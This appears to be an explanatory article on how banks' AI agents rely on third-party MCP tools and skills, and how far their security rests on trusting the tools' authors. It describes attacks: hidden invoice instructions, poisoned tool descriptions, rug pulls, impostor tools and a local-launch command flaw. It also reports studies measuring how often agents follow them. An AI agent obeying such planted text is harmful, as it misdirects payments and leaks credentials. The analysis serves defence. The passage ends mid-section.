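# Security of third-party tools in banks' AI agents, and how far it rests on trust in the tools' authors

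## How a bank's AI agent comes to use tools written by others

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions outside the model, such as database queries or payments. Banks now use agents to vet new clients, repair faulty payment instructions and answer clients' questions about transfers. A bank can write some of its agent's tools itself and get others from data vendors, software companies or volunteers who publish code for anyone to use. A tool's author is the person or firm that writes it and can change it. A careless or hostile author could harm a bank through its agent. The security of third-party tools depends on how much of that harm the bank can prevent with its own limits, and how much it has to trust the author not to cause.

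A language model by itself produces only text. If a clerk wants it to pay a bill, it can write out the steps, but the clerk has to carry them out. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user of such a model as its hands. An agent can carry out the steps itself by running a loop. Observer's *Banking’s Next Interface Isn’t an App. It’s an A.I. Agent* (2026) explains that the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and decides on the next step, repeating this until it has finished the task. The model chooses the order of the steps as it goes, based on what it has read so far, whereas the programmers of an ordinary payment system fix the order in advance.

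The host is the application that runs the model and connects it to tools. The model can only propose a tool call; the host, which is conventional software, carries it out or refuses. A host and a tool need a common format to work together, usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard, and it can run on the same computer as the host or on a remote one. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so the figure gives only a loose idea of how many firms use MCP.

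An agent may also load a skill, which is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a task. A skill for invoices might direct the model to match each invoice to a purchase order and to stop if the amounts differ. Each of the ten ready-made agents in Anthropic's *Agents for financial services*, from May 2026, combines skills with connectors to outside data and further models for sub-tasks. Because the model is meant to follow a skill, a bank that installs one written by an outsider lets that outsider write part of the agent's instructions.

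### An invented bank and its invoices

The following example and its figures are invented. A bank uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent pays 400 invoices a day, averaging $5,000 each, from an account that holds $40 million. At $2 million a day, the account covers twenty days of payments, and its balance is 8,000 times the average invoice.

The agent has four tools. An open-source invoice reader extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the account to pay from a PDF. A free company-registry lookup, which its author hosts online, returns a company's registered name, its number and whether it is still active. A sanctions-screening service, which the bank buys under contract, compares the supplier's name with governments' lists of people and firms that banks may not pay. The fourth tool, which the bank wrote itself, makes the payment.

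Only the payment tool moves money, but the model chooses the payee and the amount based on information from the other three tools, all written by outsiders.

### One call, from description to result

Suppose an invoice for $4,800 arrives from Harrow Paper Ltd, and the agent needs to know whether such a company exists.

Before the agent can call the registry lookup, the host asks the server for a list of its tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema, a machine-readable statement of the inputs the tool accepts. The registry's entry might have the name "find_company", a sentence explaining that the tool retrieves registration details, and one required input, the company's name. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host combines the entries from all its servers into a single list and makes it available to the model.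 The tool's author writes the description, and the model relies on it to learn what the tool does and when to use it.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to change the list of tools it offers over time. A host can subscribe to notices of changes, but the protocol does not guarantee that every notice arrives, so a carefully designed host also fetches the list again at intervals.

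Next, the model chooses a tool based on the invoice's fields, the bank's instructions and the four tool descriptions. It writes a request containing the tool's name, "find_company", and the input, "Harrow Paper Ltd". MCP's maintainers call tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person picking each one. Unless the bank has built the check into the host, the model must infer that it should look up the company in the registry after reading an invoice, and no code guarantees that it will.

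The host then intercepts the request and can pass the call on, refuse it or show it to a person first. The maintainers recommend that a person always be able to deny a call, and that the host display the inputs before it sends them. Both are recommendations, so a host that asks nobody still conforms to the standard. In the invented bank, the agent uses four tools on each of 400 invoices a day, which makes at least 1,600 calls. A clerk who spent one minute on each call would need nearly 27 hours. Checking only the payments would still take six hours and 40 minutes.

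If the tool requires it, the host attaches a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves on whose behalf a program is acting. For remote servers, the maintainers recommend tokens issued through OAuth, a common standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without giving it the password. The model does not need to see the credential, and Anthropic offers managed vaults for storing credentials with the agents it hosts. The invoice reader needs no credential to parse a PDF, and the registry lookup may require a free key at most. The screening service requires the key that comes with the bank's subscription, and the payment tool requires a credential that gives access to the account holding $40 million.

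When the tool runs, the server executes the author's code on the inputs it has received, in this case on a machine that nobody at the bank has seen. The protocol limits what the author learns. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and a server receives only the information it needs and cannot look into other servers. The registry's operator should therefore receive "Harrow Paper Ltd" but not the invoice. However, the model fills in the inputs, and if it copies the payment details into the company-name field, the operator receives those too unless the host stops the call. The host can monitor the request and the answer, but not what happens on the remote machine.

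The server returns text or structured data, which the host adds to the conversation. If the call fails, the server returns an error message that the model can use to correct its request and try again. If the registry lists Harrow Paper as active, the model moves on to the sanctions check and then to the payment.

An outsider's words thus reach the model twice in each call, in the tool's description and in its result. Language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text and do not reliably distinguish them. In a prompt injection, the model follows text it received as data as if it were an instruction. For example, a fraudster could send the invented bank an invoice with a line in white type on a white background, asking for payment to a different account. The invoice reader would extract that line with the rest of the text, and the model might act on it, even though the invoice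 reader's author had done nothing wrong.

American Banker's *Unpatched AI flaw poses risk to banking sector* describes a demonstration of such an attack by the security firm OX Security in April 2026. Hidden instructions in web content led an AI coding tool to rewrite its own configuration and run the attacker's code. MCP's maintainers guard against one narrow version of the problem by requiring hosts to distrust a tool's labels about its own behaviour unless the labels come from a trusted server.

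### Three ways of getting a tool

The invented bank got its three outside tools in three different ways, and each leaves the author with a different hold on the agent.

The invoice reader is a package that the bank runs itself. The bank's engineers downloaded the code and can read it, stay on one version and choose when to update. The author may not know that the bank uses it. The drawback is that a stranger's code runs inside the bank, with whatever access the machine allows it.

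Even the way a host starts such a program can be a weak point. A host commonly launches a local MCP server by running a command on its own machine. OX Security found that Anthropic's published code passes this command directly to a highly privileged operating system function, so anyone who can alter the command can run whatever they like. OX estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable. OX said Anthropic called the behaviour expected and left it to developers to keep unsafe input out. American Banker reported that Anthropic had declined to change the underlying code.

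The registry lookup runs on its author's server, so none of the author's code enters the bank, and the bank's engineers can't read the code or keep using a fixed version. The author can rewrite the program between one call and the next, and the bank will notice only if the description or the answers look different. The author also sees every query, and over a few months the queries reveal who the bank's suppliers are and roughly when their invoices arrive. Because the service is free, the bank has little claim on the author if it stops working or starts giving wrong answers.

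Technically, the sanctions-screening service is much like the registry lookup, in that the supplier runs the code, can change it and sees the queries. Unlike the lookup, the screening service comes under a contract with a known company, which the bank pays. The contract can require notice of changes or compensation for failures. Banks that adopt Anthropic's finance agents can use many suppliers of roughly this kind, as Anthropic lists connectors to FactSet, S&P Capital IQ, Morningstar and others. One connector, from the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet, supplies verified business identities, which is close to what the invented bank gets from its free lookup.

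The bank's own payment tool belongs to none of these groups. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) similarly distinguished a company's internal servers, which require the company's own login, from a server that someone found at random on the internet.

The bank also does not always deal directly with a tool's author. It may fetch the invoice reader from a public repository that someone other than the author maintains. A company may host a lookup that a volunteer wrote, and the screening firm may have built its product on open-source packages by authors the bank has never heard of.

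### What banks have deployed by late 2026

Many banks are trying out agents, but far fewer depend on them. In a KPMG survey of June 2026, 51% of banks were piloting agents, according to InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (2026). Fewer than 10% of banks ran AI of any kind on critical production work, according to research by the consultancy Capgemini that American Banker cited in April.

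The closest real counterpart to the invented agent works at BNY, a New York bank that moves $2.5 trillion in transactions a day. Microsoft, one of its suppliers, reports that BNY has nearly 140 "digital employees", each made up of several agents and each with login credentials and a human supervisor. The first one that BNY built for payments reads the vendor's address on a cross-border payment and calls a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in Britain, South Africa or Western Australia. It then checks the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. Checks that took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds. Microsoft does not name the mapping service's supplier, though the service's results help determine the corrected payment. In December 2025 OpenAI, another supplier, also listed validating payment instructions among the digital employees' tasks.

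Richard James, head of AI product at UBS, said that the bank's agents can execute trades and money transfers once an adviser has approved them. InvestmentNews reported that Goldman Sachs is working with Anthropic to automate transaction accounting and client vetting.

JPMorgan Chase has given its staff an agent that can "take action across the firm", according to *Future-Ready by Design* (2026), a letter from its chief operating officer. In June its chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, told CNBC that within the year the bank would have agents that run for an hour or two, according to Quartz (2026). In October its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the bank uses agents internally and plans to use them with customers, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026).

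Banks have mostly not disclosed how their agents connect to tools. JPMorgan Chase, Citi and BNY had announced groundwork for agents by April 2026, but American Banker found that the banks building them had not specified whether they use MCP or something else. Microsoft's account of BNY names no agent protocol, and neither does InvestmentNews' report on UBS. Grasshopper Bank, in New York, uses MCP, as does Sygnum, a Swiss digital-asset bank that tested an agent on live blockchain transactions in May 2026. The Paypers' *Sygnum pilots AI agent for live digital asset transactions* describes a server that the bank's own team built, with Claude as the model and the client signing every transaction on a personal device. Sygnum had not yet opened the agent to clients.

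Morgan Stanley and Danske Bank have named MCP as well, but for the reverse arrangement, in which the bank supplies the tools and the customer brings the agent. The Paypers' *Danske Bank pilots MCP Server for AI banking access* (2026) describes corporate customers connecting Claude or ChatGPT to their own account data. JPMorgan Chase, however, blocks outside agents from customers' accounts, according to Hong's *'You don't want rogue agents'* (2026). It is harder still to establish who wrote the tools that a bank's own agents call. Sygnum says it built its server itself, but the published accounts of the agents at BNY, UBS and JPMorgan Chase do not identify who wrote their tools.

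## What it means to trust a tool's author

In computer security, a component is trusted if the system's security can break when it fails or behaves maliciously, and trustworthy if the evidence justifies confidence in it. A component can therefore be trusted without being trustworthy. The way a bank builds its system determines which components are trusted, but it can't make them trustworthy.

The invented bank's invoice reader is trusted, because the agent sends money to the account number it extracts. If the reader returned a different number, through a bug or because its author wanted it to, the agent would pay the wrong party. But the bank has little evidence that the reader is trustworthy. Its author is a volunteer whom nobody at the bank has met, and the engineers chose the package because it worked on the invoices they tried. A package can also be trustworthy without being trusted.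 A software firm with a long record of careful work might supply one that draws charts for the staff newsletter, on a machine that holds nothing else, and the bank's security wouldn't depend on it. A bank should want as few components as possible to be trusted in this technical sense.

Trusting a tool's author involves relying on their honesty, their competence and their continued control of their own accounts and code, each of which can fail separately. Honesty failed when the maintainer of FakerJS, a software package, poisoned it, an example given in Freestyle's *The missing trust model in AI Tools* (2025). Competence can fail even at a reputable firm. According to American Banker, Anthropic patched a critical flaw in MCP Inspector, its tool for developers, in June 2025 after researchers at Oligo Security disclosed it.

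Control fails when someone else decides what the author's users receive, so a bank that has picked an honest and competent author may still install a stranger's code. A thief with the volunteer's password could publish a new version of the invoice reader under the volunteer's name. An impostor could also publish a package with a nearly identical name and wait for engineers to mistype the real one. In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, OX Security reports that it tried to place a malicious test entry in 11 registries, the catalogues from which people install MCP servers, and succeeded in nine.

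The bank can learn little about one of these qualities from evidence about another. If it runs the reader on 1,000 old invoices and finds no errors, it has learned something about the author's competence. It has learned much less about the author's honesty, because a hostile author would make the reader work correctly during a test, and nothing about who will have the author's password next month.

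### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made the best-known argument for judging the programmer instead of the program. In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), he described how he had hidden a secret way into Unix that nobody could find by reading its code. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) describes the lecture's topic as supply chain security, a term that did not yet exist when he gave it in October 1983.

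Thompson's method used a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the binary code a machine runs. He altered the compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone reading the login program's source would find nothing wrong, but the alteration would be obvious in the compiler's source. He therefore added another alteration, which inserted both alterations whenever the compiler translated its own source. He compiled this version once, installed the binary, and deleted the alterations from the source. The source of both programs was then clean, but every new compiler built from it with the altered binary still contained both alterations.

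Thompson showed why this works with two simpler demonstrations. He first wrote a program that produces a copy of its own source, and noted that such a program can carry any amount of extra material. He then showed that a compiler can retain a fact that its source no longer contains. A programmer first defines a certain symbol in the compiler's source as character number 11, the vertical tab. Once that version is in use, the programmer can rewrite the source to define the symbol in terms of itself, and the number 11 remains only in the binary.

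Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code, and suggested that trusting the people who wrote the code may matter more. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the lecture, Thompson confirmed that he had used the attack internally. Someone in another department noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. The department rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, a lower-level language, and unintentionally removed the attack.

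Thompson's demonstration proves that reading a program's source cannot establish what the program will do. The invented bank's engineers could study every line of the invoice reader and still run something different if they downloaded a ready-built copy or used a compromised compiler. Whoever wrote the registry lookup wouldn't need Thompson's trick to hide malicious code, because the bank can't read that tool's source.

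Thompson's lecture does not prove that trusting a tool's author is enough. The volunteer who wrote the invoice reader also used a compiler, and probably other people's packages, and could pass on a hidden flaw without knowing it. The lecture also does not prove that every other defence fails. The department that found the growing compiler was looking at the binary, not the source. Thompson also did not address limits on what a running program can reach, and a secret password is useless to someone who cannot get to the login screen. Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, took the lecture as a reason to treat important systems as fundamentally untrustworthy and to put independent technical and procedural limits on them.

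Thompson's moral, taken literally, is that nobody can trust code they did not entirely create themselves. No bank can meet that standard, because it would have to write its own operating system and the microcode inside its processors. The moral also doesn't help a bank choose between an invoice reader from a volunteer and one from a well-known supplier.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that an agent's safety rests on its tools' authors has four premises:

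1. A tool's author shapes what the agent reads, what code runs for it and what results it gets back.
2. Checks before use do not settle how the tool will behave later.
3. Contracts and supervision move or compensate a loss but do not prevent it.
4. Limits on a tool cannot go below what its job requires.

If all four hold, some of the bank's security always rests on the author.

Freestyle illustrates premise 1 with an imagined online shop. The shop's agent sends sellers' photos to an outside tool that checks them for nudity or violence. The tool requests extra inputs, including the cookies that keep the shop's staff logged in, and the model supplies them. The tool then returns an instruction to fetch every seller's profile and send it to the tool's author. The profile-fetching tool, which the shop wrote, works correctly throughout. An author can also put instructions in the tool's description,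 a technique called tool poisoning.

Premise 2 is strongest for tools that run on someone else's machine. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* warns of "rug pull" attacks, in which the tools or descriptions on a remote server change after a customer has approved them. The July 2026 revision of MCP also lets a server offer different tools depending on the host's credential. A server can use this to show callers only the tools they are allowed to use, but a bank that tests a service with a trial key may see a different list from the one its live agent sees.

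The bank can keep the invoice reader on one version, so the premise is weaker for that tool. Freestyle proposed something similar for remote tools. The host would store a checksum, a short fingerprint of the tool's definition, and refuse the tool if the fingerprint changed. This would also block legitimate updates to the definition, and it would miss a change in the code behind an unchanged description. Even unchanged code can behave differently depending on its input. Thompson's compiler misbehaved only when it compiled particular programs, and a malicious invoice reader could likewise work perfectly until it received an invoice above $100,000.

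Premise 3 is too strong. A supplier that has to pay for its failures has a reason to avoid them, so a contract may well make a loss less likely. But a contract can't stop a wrong payment from going out, and the bank remains answerable to its regulators whatever the supplier promised. The bank also has no contract for the invoice reader or the registry lookup.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. The invoice reader can do its job without an internet connection, the payment credential or any file except the invoice, so the bank can take all of those away. But the reader has to report an account number, and the bank could block every wrong number only if it already knew the right one, in which case it wouldn't need the reader to supply it. The bank often does know the right number. Premise 4 holds for any given job, but the bank chooses the job, so it can take account numbers from its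 own supplier records, use the reader only for amounts and dates, and limit the reader further.

The argument can support either the strong conclusion that a bank cannot safely use an outside tool unless it trusts the author, or the weaker one that the trust a bank needs depends on the limits placed on the tool. The strong conclusion follows only if "safe" means that no loss is possible. Employing a clerk would also be unsafe by that standard, because a clerk can cause losses too.

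Suppose the invoice reader runs on a machine that also holds the payment credential. A hostile author could then try to steal the whole $40 million in the account. Now suppose that the reader can only return text, that the host refuses any amount above the matching purchase order, and that the bank discovers misdirected payments by the end of each day. The same author could then divert at most one day's payments, about $2 million. A bank that accepted the strong conclusion would put its effort into investigating the volunteer, and might still be wrong about them, while a bank that accepted the weak one would start by moving the credential off that machine.

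### Trusted servers in MCP

The rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) rely partly on trust in tools' authors. The November 2025 *Specification* describes tools as arbitrary code execution, meaning that a tool may run any code its author likes. Hosts should therefore treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. MCP's maintainers acknowledge that the protocol cannot enforce this.

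"Trusted" has its everyday meaning here, so a trusted server is one that somebody has decided to believe. The maintainers leave that decision to each host. In the technical sense, a server is trusted if the agent relies on it for account numbers, whether or not the host has decided to believe its descriptions.

The July 2026 revision keeps the trust rule as a requirement for annotations, the labels a server uses to describe how its tools behave. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major changes, mostly to how hosts and servers exchange messages, and none changes the trust rule. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* says the revision moves critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

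Under the revision's rules for tools, a Model Context Protocol server must validate its inputs, control access, limit how often callers can use it and clean up its outputs. These duties help if the server's author is honest but careless, though a hostile author can ignore them undetected. The maintainers also advise hosts to check each result against the format the tool has declared. This check would catch an account number with a missing digit, but not a correctly formatted number for a thief's account.

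A host that wants to apply the trust rule also has to know which server it is using. Names are unreliable because two servers can share a name and each offer a tool called "search". HashiCorp warns that a malicious server can use this kind of overlap to override a trusted server's tools. The maintainers recommend that hosts tell such tools apart, for example by adding a prefix that identifies the server.

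Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group, a forum open to anyone, is working on how a host can confirm a server's identity and verify a package before launching it. The group is also considering whether a change to an approved tool should count as a routine new version, require fresh approval or be treated as a security event. These unsettled questions concern the author's continued control of the tool, and premise 2 will remain hard to assess until hosts have good ways of dealing with them. Identity is one of the five priorities in the protocol's August 2026 roadmap, but that work is mainly meant to help servers identify agents. Tool annotations are not among the priorities.

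### Labels that may be false

The maintainers have argued about annotations since they first considered them. Since March 2025, a server has been able to annotate a tool with four yes-or-no labels, which indicate whether the tool changes anything, whether the change could destroy something, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. A host could use these labels to decide when to ask a person. In the invented bank, where a clerk would need nearly 27 hours to check one day's calls, skipping the check for every tool labelled "read-only" would save a lot of time.

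During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use a label it knew it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. According to Model Context Protocol, the maintainers compromised. They called every annotation a hint, required hosts to distrust hints by default, and let each host decide how much to trust a particular server's hints.

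The argument against the labels is that dishonest authors gain the most from them. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. If the invented bank's host skipped the clerk for every tool with that label, the registry lookup's author would in effect decide whether the clerk saw the call. Even an honest label can mislead, because a tool's danger depends on what other tools the agent has. A tool that searches email does little harm alone, but much more if the agent can also read a stranger's instructions and send data out.

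The labels are useful to a company that runs its own servers, because it knows who wrote them and can base rules on them. A host can also combine a label with other evidence, so that one false label doesn't determine its decision. The defaults are cautious, since a host should assume that an unlabelled tool may change and destroy things. A host also risks little by acting on a stranger's label that makes a tool look more dangerous, because at worst it asks a clerk an unnecessary question.

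By March 2026, contributors had made five proposals for new annotations or related features. GitHub and OpenAI staff jointly wrote one, on trust and data sensitivity, after finding gaps while using MCP in production. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected to an early draft of another proposal because he couldn't see what a host would do differently with the new labels. The maintainers now suggest asking whether a proposed label is a hint or a contract. If a label is useful only when it is true, they think something else should enforce the behavior it describes, such as network controls or a sandbox (a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach).

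This is close to the weak conclusion, because the guarantees come from limits that work even if the author lies. But the maintainers report that most hosts still treat a server as trusted once it is installed and make no further distinctions. If an engineer installs a registry lookup to try it out, the host may give its labels the same weight as those of the bank's own payment tool.

### Whether launching a local program is a flaw

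In April 2026, OX Security and Anthropic disagreed over who should secure the step in which a host starts a local server. Anthropic's code passes a launch command to the operating system, which runs it even if no server starts. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, when the researchers entered commands unrelated to MCP, the host returned an error but still ran them.

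OX's best argument is that the problem is widespread and that the tens of thousands of developers who build on the same code can't all be expected to find and fix it themselves. It counted more than 150 million downloads of the affected code, ran its own commands on six live commercial platforms, and made over 30 disclosures to individual projects. It wants the official software kits to launch only commands on an approved list, or only programs declared in advance in a manifest, so that every project using the kits would inherit the protection. OX sells products that detect this pattern, so it benefits from concern about the problem, but its attacks worked regardless of its motives.

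Anthropic called the behaviour expected and told OX that it was not a valid vulnerability, because a user has to approve the change to the file that holds the command. OX found one clear exception in Windsurf, an AI coding program, where hidden text could trigger the attack without any action by the user. OX also listed Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini-CLI as vulnerable, but attacks on those required some action by the user.

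The best argument for Anthropic's side is that a launcher is meant to start local servers, which means running programs, and a malicious program can do harm as soon as it runs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server already has code execution "by virtue of being run", and that whoever deploys it with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation. Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*.

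An approved list can also be bypassed. OX got past one in a product called Upsonic through the arguments it gave to npx and npm, two permitted commands that download and run packages. Developers can secure their own installations. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* acknowledges that GitHub's withstood OX's tests, but adds that OX's many successes show how often other developers fail.

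Several other companies and projects gave OX much the same answer as Anthropic. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes LangChain, which makes software for building agents, as saying that application authors are responsible for checking untrusted input. Cursor replied that the user must accept the change, and FastMCP said that launching a program was part of the design. Google called the problem a known issue in Gemini-CLI and did not plan to fix it soon. The blog's author takes the agreement as a sign of shallow thinking about threats. It could equally mean that the companies understand the design in the same way, though they all also benefit from leaving the work to somebody else.

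User approval is a weak defence. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, proposed a rule, since adopted, that hosts offering one-click installation of local servers must show the user the full, exact command, warn of the danger and wait for consent. Delimarsky conceded that users may still approve malicious commands, and that a skilled attacker can make a command look legitimate. After OX's report, Anthropic updated its security guidance to advise developers to use MCP adapters with caution, especially those that launch local programs.

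Each side's argument holds for a different attacker. If a fraudster changes the command that starts the invented bank's invoice reader, the tool's author is not at fault, and a well-made restriction in the software kit could stop the attack. The bank is then relying on the kit's authors, who are also outsiders. If the attacker is the tool's own author, the restriction doesn't help, because the bank has approved the command and the hostile code is part of the program it starts. OX recommends a sandbox for that case, and the MCP project likewise leaves isolation to whoever runs the server.

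## What a tool's author controls, and whether the model notices

Premise 1 of the argument concerns what a tool's author controls, which is the tool's description, code and results. The author can often change all three after the bank has approved the tool. This control follows from how agents work, but only experiments can show how often a model will go along with a hostile author. Experiments from 2026 suggest that it depends on what the author attempts. Recent models ignore most planted instructions to steal something, but they accept most false data.

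### The author's channels in the invented bank

The registry lookup's author writes the tool's description, a short text included in the model's input for each of the day's 400 invoices, whether or not the agent uses the lookup. A hostile author could plant instructions in that text to influence how the agent pays, even though the tool is only meant to check company registrations. This attack is called tool poisoning. The author could also use the tool's schema to request the invoice amount and account number, when the lookup needs only a company's name.

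A tool's code matters most for the invoice reader, the only third-party tool that runs inside the bank. If its code copied a payment credential from the same machine, the copying would not appear in the model's input, because the host adds only the invoice reader's answer to the conversation.

The bank can restrict the tool's code, but it still needs the result. An author can put an instruction or false information into that result. The invoice reader could return every field correctly except the account number. Its author could have written their own account number into the code months earlier, so the substitution would work even without an internet connection.

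The other two tools' authors would gain less directly. If the registry lookup reports a dissolved company as active, somebody still has to send an invoice in that company's name. If the screening service clears a supplier on a sanctions list, the money goes to a party the bank is not allowed to pay, and the bank may have to answer to a regulator.

The registry's author and the screening firm can make their tools harmful at any time after the bank has approved them. The volunteer who wrote the invoice reader can do so only when the bank installs a new version, unless the harmful behaviour was there from the start. In that case, the invoice reader could count invoices and process the first 10,000 correctly, which would take the bank 25 days, before altering any.

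### How one tool's description can misuse another tool

The bank wrote its own payment tool, but even if the code has no flaws, the tool pays whomever the model names. The registry lookup's author may therefore be able to get the $40 million without tampering with the payment tool.

A tool's author can affect how the model uses other tools through the model's context, the text from which the model works out its next step. This text contains the bank's instructions and all four tool descriptions. Labels may show which tool each description belongs to, but nothing stops a sentence in one description from affecting how the model uses another tool. If the lookup's description contains a false rule about payments, the model may treat it as one of the bank's rules and write its request to the payment tool accordingly. To the host, this looks like an approved agent calling an approved tool with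 a valid credential and correctly formatted inputs. This can happen without the agent ever calling the lookup, so an engineer who monitors the lookup's calls would find nothing.

In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy called a program in the agent's position a "confused deputy". The agent has the authority to make payments and uses it on behalf of someone who doesn't. One remedy in ordinary software is to require each request to carry proof of whose authority it uses, but a sentence in a model's context carries no such proof.

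*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a poisoned tool description can make an agent call a different, honest tool that is more powerful than the one it would normally use. In each of the 548 cases, the agent receives a request and has access to the honest tool that would normally handle it, a more powerful honest tool, and a poisoned tool from another server. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the powerful tool, and fails if it calls the normal tool or the poisoned one. The cases come from MCPTox, an earlier collection built on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. One language model drafted the poisoned descriptions, a second tried them out on sample requests, and a third judged whether they looked malicious. The first model then revised its text using the results, for up to three rounds.

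They tested nine models in 12 settings, running three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Success rates ranged from 7.4% for Qwen3-8b without reasoning to 84.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo. In every setting, the automatically written descriptions succeeded more often than the handwritten ones in MCPTox, though by less than one percentage point for DeepSeek-R1.

A low attack success rate in this experiment does not mean that the model detected the attack. When the attack failed on Qwen3-8b, the model had mostly either used the normal tool as if the poisoned description were not there or called the poisoned tool itself. Reasoning raised the success rate on all three Qwen3 models, including from 28.8% to 69.9% on Qwen3-32b. Models that give more weight to tool descriptions seem easier to mislead with them.

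A bank can't estimate its own risk from these figures. Li and colleagues ran each setting only once, and even the strongest models they tested are well behind those of late 2026. They counted tool calls, not losses, and their overall rates combine many kinds of tools and don't report financial ones separately. But the experiment shows that a tool's author can cause an agent to use a tool somebody else wrote, even if the agent never calls the author's own.

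### Getting the agent to choose the wrong tool

The invented agent has one tool for each job, so the tools' authors don't have to compete for its calls. Other agents choose among hundreds of tools, and they must pick a hostile author's tool before its false results can do damage.

*A2M*, by a separate team (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), presents software that works on both steps. It first tries out names and descriptions until the agent picks the malicious tool, then uses records of the agent's runs to revise what the tool returns. The agent was given 95 everyday tasks in six areas, including finance, and 70 MCP servers with 527 tools in total. The four attacks aimed to run up the cost of the task, steal a secret key from the computer's files, tamper with the agent's settings, and make the task fail.

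The team developed the attacks against GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, which called the malicious tool in 93.6% of cases on average. The cost attack multiplied the agent's spending by 32, and the other three attacks succeeded 74.4% of the time on average. When the team tried the same malicious tools unchanged on four other models, those models still called them in 63.6% of cases, but the average success rate of those three attacks fell to 24.5%.

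GPT-5 called the malicious tool in 65% to 76% of cases, depending on the attack's aim, but the attacks succeeded much less often. It never handed over the key or changed the settings, though the attack on the task itself succeeded in 22% of cases. The two zeros are encouraging, but Li and colleagues had tuned the attack to a different model, and an attacker who expected GPT-5 would tune it to GPT-5. Li and colleagues report no separate result for the finance tasks.

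The attacker also doesn't need to know what the user will ask. The team developed tool descriptions using ten tasks, then tested them on 50 new but similar requests. The five models chose the malicious tool in 74% to 90% of cases.

An impostor can avoid much of this effort by copying a tool the agent already has. Suppose an engineer at the invented bank connects a second server for another purpose, and it also lists a tool called "find_company". The model then has two tools that appear to do the same job, and the listings may contain nothing that proves who provides them.

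In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) tested this in November 2026 with one honest server and one hostile server. The honest server offered a tool that fetches and stores a dataset, so the task was not financial. The researchers varied the name, description and schema of the hostile server's tool in 12 combinations. They ran each combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 3,000 trials.

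When the impostor copied the original's name and description and accepted the same inputs, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 chose it every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 84% of trials and otherwise asked the user which tool to use. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it in 6% and asked in the other 94%. Half of the requests stressed the intended provider or the trusted destination, but this made no difference for the three models that always chose the impostor.

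The 100% rates probably overstate how persuasive the impostor was. The two listings were identical, so a random guess would have picked the impostor about half the time. A model that picked it every time may simply have favoured a position in the list. When the impostor shared only the name, with an unrelated description and unsuitable inputs, no model picked it in more than 2% of trials.

Another comparison is better evidence that wording matters. The researchers gave the hostile tool an unrelated name and the right inputs, and repeated the test with five such names. When its description was a plain copy of the honest tool's, four of the five models never chose it. When the description also presented the tool as approved and secure, DeepSeek V3 chose it in about 70% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 46%, GPT-5.4 in 25% and Qwen3.7 Max in 20%. Claude Sonnet 5 never chose it, but asked the user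 in 22% of trials. A hostile author can also write "approved", so a model that gives the word any weight is relying on the author's honesty.

Asking is safer than guessing, but it takes a lot of a clerk's time. If the invented agent asked about 94% of its lookups, a clerk would have to answer about 376 questions a day and would need to know which server was genuine. The host is better placed to settle the question than the clerk or the model, because it tracks which connection each tool came from and could act before the model receives the list.

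### Servers that behave well at first

A tool can become malicious even after the bank has chosen it correctly. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) tested servers that return genuine results for a set number of calls and then alter later results, without changing the tools' descriptions. A published email package, postmark-mcp, changed in a similar way in 2025, when an update began sending copies of messages to an outside address after fifteen clean versions.

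This is the only one of the four experiments to report a separate result for financial tasks. It used 360 tasks, with 90 each in financial analysis, navigation, web browsing and code repository management. The six models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.5 Flash. The researchers counted an attack as a success if the agent's final answer adopted the server's manipulated result, and as a failure if the answer was correct or the agent pointed out the manipulation. They excluded sessions in which the agent never received an altered result.

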